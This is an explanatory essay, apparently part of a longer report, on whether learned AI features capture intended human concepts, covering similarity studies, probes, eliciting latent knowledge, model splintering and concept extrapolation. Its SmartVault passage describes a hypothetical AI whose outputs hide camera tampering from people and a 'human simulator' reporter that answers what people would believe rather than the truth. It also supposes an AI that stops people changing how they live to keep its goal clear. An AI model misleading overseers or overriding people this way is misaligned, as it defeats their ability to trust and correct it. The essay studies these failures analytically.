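| Second cat | First cat | First cat | 1 |

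The score falls to 0.33, although neither model has changed. The first collection was too small to show the difference. With k = 3, every tank would score 1 again, because both models would select the other three tanks.

A high score can also come from a shared shortcut, since two models that both group tanks by light would agree perfectly. A low score does not prove that the picture model fails to represent tank type, because tank type may affect its similarities less than light does.

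A **linear probe** tests for one concept at a time. Researchers label some inputs and fit a weighted sum of the features that is positive when the concept applies and negative when it does not. In an example from *Elementary Condensation*, a probe on a tiny language model identifies the topic "animals" with perfect accuracy, but it is unclear whether the feature describes a single word or the whole text.

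A probe trained on the parable's photographs could score 100 percent by using brightness. If the network has 768 features and there are only 500 labelled pictures, some weighted sum of the features will almost always fit the labels, even random ones, so only accuracy on new pictures matters. A probe can also fail even though the features contain the information. The true rule in LaBonte and Muthukumar's experiment was whether two features match, which no weighted sum of the two can compute.

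### Whether models of pictures and text converge

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had representations more similar to one another. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, but the highest similarity score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 was noise or a real difference.

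Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with a larger collection, as in the tank example. The original test had 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With k = 10, a vision model and a language model had an overlap of 0.135, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. When they searched 15 million pairs for neighbours, the overlap fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection alone does not explain the drop.

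Koepke and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car. In a large collection, the vision model may match it to another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. The overlap stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection, at 1 percent of its size. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Richer captions reduced the gap, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail explains only part of it.

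Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that other measures, which compare the overall arrangement of items, give higher scores to networks with more features per layer, even if the features are random. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours networks with more layers.

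To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They then used a threshold τ that such shuffled scores exceed no more than 5 percent of the time:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A raw score s of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

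Koepke and colleagues point out that ten neighbours are about 1 percent of the 1,024 items in the collection, so the remaining agreement may again concern broad categories. That explanation fits both sets of results. In the tank case, the two kinds of model would share the category "tank" but may not arrange tanks by country of origin in the same way.

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they had found the categories that exist in reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) agrees that models share structure but argues that networks cannot converge on a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. A person who wants a tank classifier can ignore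 this dispute, because the classifier needs only a feature for tank type. But an average agreement score does not show whether a model has that feature, since models may agree on most pictures and still diverge on US tanks in sunshine. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how well vision models agree about individual pictures, and uses this to select pictures that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

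### Comparing models with people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested vision models on three types of odd-one-out question. One type compared objects from very different categories, another compared objects within one category, and the third tested the boundary between categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues then retrained the models to answer more like people. They first applied a linear transformation to the features of an existing vision model to match the THINGS judgments. This "teacher" model then judged many new triplets of photographs, and the other models learned from its answers.

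| Type of comparison | Match with people before retraining | Match after retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the test compares them with the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's choice. Before retraining, the models were worst at broad comparisons. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of Google's general-purpose models, did about as well as the better vision models did before retraining, or slightly better.

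This is compatible with the finding that models of pictures and text share broad categories, because two models can both separate lizards from fruit and still disagree with people about whether a lizard is more like a fish or a leaf. Retraining also improved the results in 32 of 40 tests in which the models had to learn each category from one labelled picture. More human-like features can therefore reduce the number of labels a person has to give.

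Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about 1,854 objects from language models. They found 66 interpretable dimensions that predicted the models' choices. These dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), models that could also process pictures matched human choices better than those that could not. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts resemble human ones but are not identical to them. Since they derived the dimensions from the models' answers, their result describes the models' behavior more directly than their internal features.

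In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared the internal features of more than 40 language models with human categories. They took 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. They used a standard algorithm to group the items by their features, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 for the features at the input and 0.55 for the best layer. BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, scored 0.60, so larger models were not necessarily more human-like.

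The same features were much worse at predicting how typical people find each member of a category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a bat. For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. A learner using these features might learn roughly what "bird" covers but be unreliable on borderline cases, where the person's labels matter most.

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. Their score for a set of groups is the sum of two parts. One is how much information an item's group gives about the item, which is 1 bit for eight items in two equal groups. The other is the average squared distance between each item's features and the centre of its group. A lower score means more efficient compression, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. However, the grouping algorithm is designed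 to reduce the second part, which gives the models' groups an advantage.

Human colour names are close to the best possible tradeoff by the efficiency measure used in Imel and Zaslavsky's *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, so whether human concepts look inefficient depends on the concepts and the measure. Imel and Zaslavsky had language models repeatedly learn and pass on artificial systems of colour names. Systems that started out random became more efficient, as they do with people. Only the strongest model, Gemini 2.0, reproduced the wide range of human systems.

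### Containing a concept, expressing it and selecting it

The hope that learned features will supply the intended concept combines three claims. Let φ(x) be the features of input x and c(x) the correct label.

1. The representation contains the concept. Some function g satisfies g(φ(x)) = c(x) for every input. This fails if two inputs with different correct labels have the same features.
2. A simple readout can express the concept. For example, g may be a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff.
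3. Training selects that readout, and not another one that fits the same labels.

Suppose a network gives each photograph two features. The first is 10 for sunshine and −10 for cloud, and the second is 1 for a Soviet tank and −1 for a US tank. A readout with weights (0, 1) always classifies the tank correctly, so the first two claims hold.

The learner starts with weights of zero and trains by gradient descent on the parable's photographs, which are labeled 1 for "Soviet" and −1 for "US". Each photograph has two features, brightness and tank type, and moves the weights in the direction of its label times its features. That direction is (10, 1) both for a Soviet tank in sunshine, 1 × (10, 1), and for a US tank under cloud, −1 × (−10, −1). Brightness therefore has ten times the weight of tank type, however long training lasts. A US tank in sunshine has features (10, −1), so its weighted sum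 is proportional to 10 × 10 − 1 = 99, and the learner classifies it as "Soviet".

Most of the evidence from similarity tests concerns the first two claims. In the experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the teacher matched 61.7 percent of people's choices after only a linear adjustment, against a limit of about 67 percent. Its features must already have contained much of what people use to judge similarity. But the adjustment required human judgments, and a learner with a few ambiguous labels might not find it.

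When the first two claims hold, the class of simple readouts is realizable. A learner that keeps several readouts, for instance by training them to disagree, can request a label for the US tank in sunshine and use it to discard the brightness readout. This works only if the person can label the tank correctly.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system called SmartVault that protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery. SmartVault has a model that predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief replace the diamond or tamper with the camera, and people would see nothing wrong in the video.

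To predict the video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the model's internal features to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers for cases simple enough for them to understand. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases people do not understand.

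Two reporters would fit such training equally well. A "direct translator" answers from the model's own knowledge, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
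| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The training cases are like the first two rows, where the reporters give the same answers. The reporters disagree in the third row, so a learner that kept both would ask the person about it. The person would answer "yes", and the learner would discard the direct translator. The deciding label would therefore remove the intended concept, whereas in the tank case it removes the shortcut.

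A mistake in the training data has the same effect. If the person mislabels one case in 10,000 because the camera footage is misleading, the human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches 9,999. To correct for such mistakes, Lang and Forré propose modeling what evaluators believe.

The first claim holds in the SmartVault example because the prediction model must take the tampering into account. The second can hold too. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the model records what is at every position in space, while a person thinks of the diamond only as "in the vault" or "out of the country". A short procedure could search the positions for the diamond and translate its location into the person's terms. The third claim may still fail because the training labels don't favour that procedure.

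Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would naturally produce an honest reporter rather than a human simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. They consider richer training data and penalties that favour direct translation, and describe how each could still fail.

The problem also affects how to interpret tests that compare a model's judgments with people's. A language model that has learned to predict what people write may pick the same odd one out from a set of items because it predicts their choice. Its high score would not show that it uses the same concept when it acts. Such a test is most informative where people judge reliably and are hard to fool.

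### Which concepts are likely to be available

The evidence is strongest for common objects. The THINGS collection contains pictures of objects, and the experiments that Shani and colleagues used cover familiar categories. Models of several kinds recover many of these groupings, though the match is far from perfect. It is less certain that they recover finer distinctions within a category, such as "Soviet tank".

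Concepts that depend on the senses or on movement may be harder to learn from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models matched people well on dimensions such as emotion but did worse on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which the study linked to its additional training on pictures. These models are old, but the finding fits Wentworth's argument, since a learner can summarize only what is in its data.

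There is much less evidence about value-laden concepts such as fairness or harm. Wentworth's hypothesis covers the things people care about, such as diamonds and other people, but an AI system could have accurate concepts of them without having a feature that represents which tradeoffs between them are acceptable. The emotion ratings are mildly encouraging because they suggest that models can learn the feelings people associate with words, but knowing that "theft" is an unpleasant word is not enough to determine whether taking food in an emergency is wrong.

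People may also disagree about where such a concept applies. Even for ordinary objects, people's agreement in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues fell from 89 percent at category boundaries to 62 percent for comparisons between broad categories. A good representation may contain several groups' versions of a concept such as "harmful content". A learner trained on one group's labels could then select that group's version and apply it accurately, while a person from another group would consider many of its answers wrong.

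## When the intended concept does not settle new cases

A learner may know whose concept to use, but the person who holds that concept may have no settled answer for a new case. Someone who knows everything about the captured Soviet tank with the American gun, engine and crew may still not know whether to call it "Soviet".

### Features that come apart

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" in 2020. A concept splinters when the features it depends on stop going together because the situation, or the learner's model of the world, has changed. Honour, for instance, once combined reputation, chastity, integrity and vengeance, and people in cultures built around it probably felt it was a single thing.

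Armstrong's main example, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, has two kinds of object. "Rubes" are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. "Bleggs" are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose a person teaches a robot to sort them by colour alone. Then a red, furred egg arrives that contains vanadium and does not glow.

| Object | By colour | By texture | By shape | By glow | By contents |
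|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | Rube | Rube | Rube | Rube | Rube |
| Ordinary blegg | Blegg | Blegg | Blegg | Blegg | Blegg |
| Red furred egg | Rube | Blegg | Blegg | Rube | Blegg |

A majority vote of the features classifies the new object as a blegg, three to two. But a robot that cannot see inside the objects can observe only the first four features, which are split two to two.

Armstrong's *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as M = (F, E, Q), where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments the model covers, and Q is a probability distribution that links the features, for example by predicting that red objects are smooth. A second model M* refines M if it predicts at least as well and a map q takes some of its environments, E*₀, onto all the environments of M. Usually q just drops the details that M does not include.

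Now let R be a reward function on the old model, such as the number of rubes. A "refactoring" of R is a reward function R* on the new model that gives the same score wherever the old model applied:

R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E*₀.

The refinement splinters R if R has either no natural refactoring or several that disagree on new cases. The same definition works for a concept if we treat the concept as a reward of 1 where it applies and 0 where it doesn't.

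The word "natural" excludes rules such as "count the red objects, except this one", which would otherwise make every concept splinter. Armstrong requires natural refactorings to be simple but does not specify how to measure simplicity, so readers applying the definition can disagree about whether a concept has splintered.

A more detailed model does not always cause splintering. If the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish-purple, and every reddish-purple object is a smooth, dark cube, all the natural refactorings still agree. The order in which the model changes can hide a split. If the robot first encounters the new object with a model that records only colour, it counts the object as red and therefore as a rube. When it later adds texture and shape, it carries over the rule "count red objects" and detects no ambiguity. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model directly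 with the original training situation.

### Why this is not a missing hypothesis

The tank learner with only brightness and contrast lacked a rule that the person already had in mind. The sorting robot may have every relevant rule, whether based on colour, texture, shape, glow or contents. All of these rules fit the past labels and the person's own past use of the word equally well. They should classify the red furred egg differently, because nothing in that past use favours one of them.

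A person who labels a US tank in sunshine is reporting what they meant all along, but a person who labels the red furred egg is partly making a decision, and another sensible person might decide differently. The robot should record labels that involve a decision separately. If it treats two people's different decisions as mistakes, it may conclude that one of them is careless.

Realizability needs a slightly different definition when the intended concept gives answers for only some inputs, because no single complete rule is then the true one. We can require only that the hypothesis class contain a complete extension of the concept that the person would accept. If that extension is among the candidates and all the candidates agree on an input, their answer is acceptable, though another answer might have been too.

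An inadequate hypothesis set can hide splintering. A robot that measures only colour and glow has two rules, and both classify the red furred egg as a rube. Because the rules agree, the robot decides without asking the person, and no one notices that there was a decision to make.

### Open texture, "grue" and rule-following

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" for the way concepts can leave new cases unsettled. We define gold by contrast with other metals, and the definition works until someone finds a substance that passes every test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Zeifert recounts in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann also imagined a gigantic cat and a friend who disappears, and held that we would hesitate about what to say in such cases. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes his thesis that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in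 all possible directions".

Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the view that a statement is meaningful only if we could verify it. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, we cannot foresee every situation in which we might apply a term, so no set of rules settles its use in all of them, and we can never conclusively verify a statement that contains it.

Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from the 1950s, looks similar but concerns evidence. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined later. Both words have exact definitions, and the next emerald will have a definite colour. The difficulty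 is explaining why past observations support one prediction and not the other. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many earlier predictions. Armstrong's requirement that refactorings be natural serves a similar purpose.

In his 1982 reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raises a doubt about whether any fact determines which concept a person intends. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You answer "125" to 68 + 57, and a sceptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Your past answers fit both rules. If you say you were following instructions for counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Your dispositions do not settle it either, because they are finite, include a tendency to make mistakes,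 and show what you would answer rather than what you should. On Kripke's reading, no fact about you alone makes it true that you meant plus, but we are still entitled to say that you did because your answers agree with other people's.

More observations would therefore resolve Goodman's case but not Kripke's. Waismann's cases are harder to classify. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Someone who hesitates to call the gigantic animal a cat may be missing a biological fact or may have no rule for such an animal. A learner can test which explanation is right by supplying more facts. If the person knows everything relevant and still hesitates, the concept is probably open.

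Kripke's sceptical argument makes little practical difference to a learner, since people agree on 68 + 57 whatever explains their agreement. Open texture matters more, because people's answers begin to diverge on cases the concept leaves unsettled.

### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

When an agent improves its model of the world, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things in a model. One such crisis occurs in Soares's example, where a system defines a diamond by its carbon atoms and later adopts a different physics.

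De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function U from an old ontology O₀ to a new one O₁, each with a finite number of states. A map φ gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function assigns each new state the average of U over that distribution. A second map goes from old states to new ones and is written φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.

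The maps should let each model simulate the other. Let Tˣ be the matrix that gives the probability of moving between states after action x, and let A be the matrix that gives the probability of each observation in each state. De Blanc's program looks for the maps that minimize the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up the KL divergences of the matrices' columns. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the observation terms, but its text describes this version.)

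In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four locations, then discovers that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best maps from ten runs matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. They split the new middle location between the old second (50.3 percent) and the old third (49.6 percent). The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

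Suppose the agent's goal had instead been to stand at the third of the four locations, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third location is two steps from the left end, but the fourth is one step from the right end. De Blanc's map gives the fourth a utility of 1 and the third a utility of about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. The choice depends only on how the two models predict movements and observations, not on why anyone wanted the agent to stand there. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

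A person and an agent can also have different models at the same time. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) represent a person's expectations as limits on how often the agent visits certain states. For example, "Never enter this room" sets the frequency for that room to zero. The person chooses a reward function that would meet these expectations if the person's model were right. The reward is misspecified if some behaviour that is optimal in the agent's model violates an expectation.

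Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no single reward function works in both models. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. In the person's model, the reward must favour the switch that is really unsafe to reach the safe state. A reward that favours the other switch would actually lead to the safe state, but the person would reject it as a mistake.

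The example depends on the agent being able to earn a reward only for pressing a switch. Each reward is for an action taken in a particular state, and the agent cannot act in either end state. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. The example therefore shows a risk in rewarding the means to a goal, but it does not show that people's goals can never carry over.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the agent should infer the expectations behind the reward, satisfy them in its own model, and recognize when it cannot. Their problem is easier than splintering because they assume that every state in the agent's model corresponds to a state in the person's. The person knows which state is safe and is wrong only about the switches. With the red furred egg, the person has no earlier expectation for the agent to infer.

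### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong proposes handling splintering with concept extrapolation, which is extending a learned concept safely to new situations. He was working on the idea at the company Aligned AI when he appeared on AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The company's method, ACE ("algorithm for concept extrapolation"), uses unlabelled data from the new situation to find several extensions of a concept, and a person can then choose one.

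In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE on a video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions, which matched these two goals. A person picked the right one by comparing two pictures.

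| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that moves right will often hit the coin by accident, so the gain over the 55.50 percent baseline is a fairer measure. That gain was 16.2 points for ACE with the human choice and 3.6 points for standard training. The ACE agent trained for an extra 100,000 steps on the new levels, a small number compared with the 200 million steps of original training. It turned back for a coin that the standard agent had passed and ignored, but it still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that half as many examples already gave good progress, and that the aim was an agent that finds the right goal the first time it encounters unfamiliar data.

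Aligned AI also released a test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them and the other faces have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include mismatched combinations. A system has to learn one classifier for expressions and another for words. With mismatches in 10 percent of the unlabelled pictures, the company's method reached 92.5 percent accuracy. It averaged 90.3 percent as the share of mismatches varied from zero to 30 percent. A mostly random method can get 75 percent on this measure. One reader commented that the task resembles sorting pictures into four clusters more than coping with an unfamiliar situation.

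ACE was proprietary until Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explained how it works. With two classifiers, training proceeds as follows:

1. Both classifiers learn to fit the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled input, the system calculates how likely it is that the first classifier answers "no" and the second "yes", and how likely the reverse is.
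3. It selects the inputs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement.
4. It trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those inputs, and puts no pressure on the others.

A developer using ACE sets a lower bound on the "mix rate", the share of unlabelled inputs on which the concepts differ. Of the two earlier methods that train networks to disagree, DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50 percent and D-BAT at about 100 percent. ACE should work at any mix rate above its bound. Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10 percent did best when the mix rate was 10 percent, and ACE with a bound of 50 percent did best at 50 percent and above but poorly below that.

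ACE's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of bound. On a set of bird images whose backgrounds imperfectly predicted the label, ACE with a bound of 50 percent was 70.9 percent accurate on its worst group, compared with 67.7 percent for DivDis and 51.1 percent for ordinary training. With a bound of 10 percent, ACE's accuracy fell to 53.9 percent. Daniels and colleagues can estimate a suitable bound from unlabelled data, but they knew the correct answers when they chose the cutoff for this estimate. They also warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about irrelevant features.

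They then tried ACE on a task like the SmartVault problem, where a model must tell real successes from cases where the measurements were tampered with. On a dataset about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method without using the separate measurements that method relies on. It was further behind on a dataset of stories.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that DivDis and D-BAT could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the unlabelled data differed from the mix that suited them. Using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. This is a problem for concepts with many features. Five features that each indicate "rube" or "blegg" can disagree in 2⁵ − 2 = 30 ways. If ACE divided a bound of 10 percent evenly among these 30 combinations,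 each would get about three inputs in every thousand.

In each of these experiments, the intended concept settles the new cases. The designers of CoinRun wanted the agent to get the coin, and everyone can tell a smile from the word "HAPPY". ACE was useful for finding the competing extensions, but the person who chose between them was reporting an intention that already existed.

### Whether a machine could extend every concept

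Ontology identification means finding the part of a trained network that corresponds to a human concept. In SmartVault, that part would be whatever the network uses to represent whether the diamond is in the vault. Researchers responding to the work on eliciting latent knowledge have argued that a fully automatic method probably cannot be both safe and general.

The argument starts with an "easy set" of cases that people can label perfectly. An automatic method uses these labels to build a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. We can then add the new "yes" cases to the easy set and run the method again. If the method succeeds every time, the process stops only when the reporter answers every case correctly.

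The proponents find this implausible because extending a concept to strange cases requires information about what people value. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog would seem healthy but starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be fine. The reporter needs information about what people care about in dogs and diamonds to treat the two cases differently, but the training data contained only answers to simple factual questions. A reporter that stops before the difficult cases needs the same information to determine where to stop. The proponents say they do not have a formal proof.

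Critics raise several objections to the argument. One is that endless improvement need not lead to a complete answer. A classifier of texts could improve forever by learning each time to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text, without learning anything about the subject. Another is that the argument assumes a suitable network always exists for the next round, and this assumption may already contain the surprising conclusion. A third is that repetition cannot create information. If two concepts fit all the easy labels but differ on a new case, a reporter that must never be wrong has to answer "no". Proponents reply that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary learning from examples. That reply works for learners that may make occasional errors, but the argument requires a reporter that makes none. Even with a 1 percent chance of error in each round, the chance of completing 100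 independent rounds without an error is only about 37 percent.

The most useful objection is that a reporter does not have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous" if someone takes the diamond apart and reassembles it, and a planner could choose actions that keep the diamond clearly intact, so the concept would not need to be complete. This objection doesn't fully answer the dog example, because a person who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules would not regard the case as ambiguous. The reporter has to recognize that a further fact, whether the dog can eat, would change the person's answer.

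### Responding to an open case

A cautious system can limit itself to cases where all the natural extensions of the concept agree. It would sort ordinary rubes and bleggs and set the red furred egg aside. Armstrong has suggested that an AI could go further and keep the world within situations where its goal remains clear. But the system still needs a standard for "natural", since some grue-like rule always disagrees. It also cannot set a case aside when the decision is urgent, and the extensions may agree on fewer cases as the world changes. An AI that kept the world familiar might have to stop people from changing how they live.

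The system can instead ask the person, but the answer may depend on how the question is worded. "Is this red object a rube?" draws attention to colour, while "Does this belong with the vanadium?" draws attention to contents. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72 percent of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain, but only 22 percent of another group preferred the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. When a concept is open, there may be no earlier intention to check these answers against. The system can ask in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the case is unsettled, but someone still has to decide which wording, if any, should count. If the system benefits from a particular answer, it should not choose the wording alone.

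People often settle new cases by considering what the old concept was for. If the factory separates rubes from bleggs to recover the metals, the red furred egg belongs with the bleggs. Armstrong suggests that machines could do a rough version of this by preserving the features that accompanied good results in the past. Patients who recovered from cancer also lived longer, so an AI that treats cancer should preserve longer survival too. But those patients also complained about pain and paid more taxes. Someone has to say which of these features matter, because a system that preserved all of them would resist anything new.

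The purposes behind a concept can also conflict in a new case. The organizers of a paragliding event had distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones for both legal and practical reasons. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The practical reasons favoured treating this pilot like the licensed ones, but the legal reasons did not, so the organizers had to decide which mattered more.
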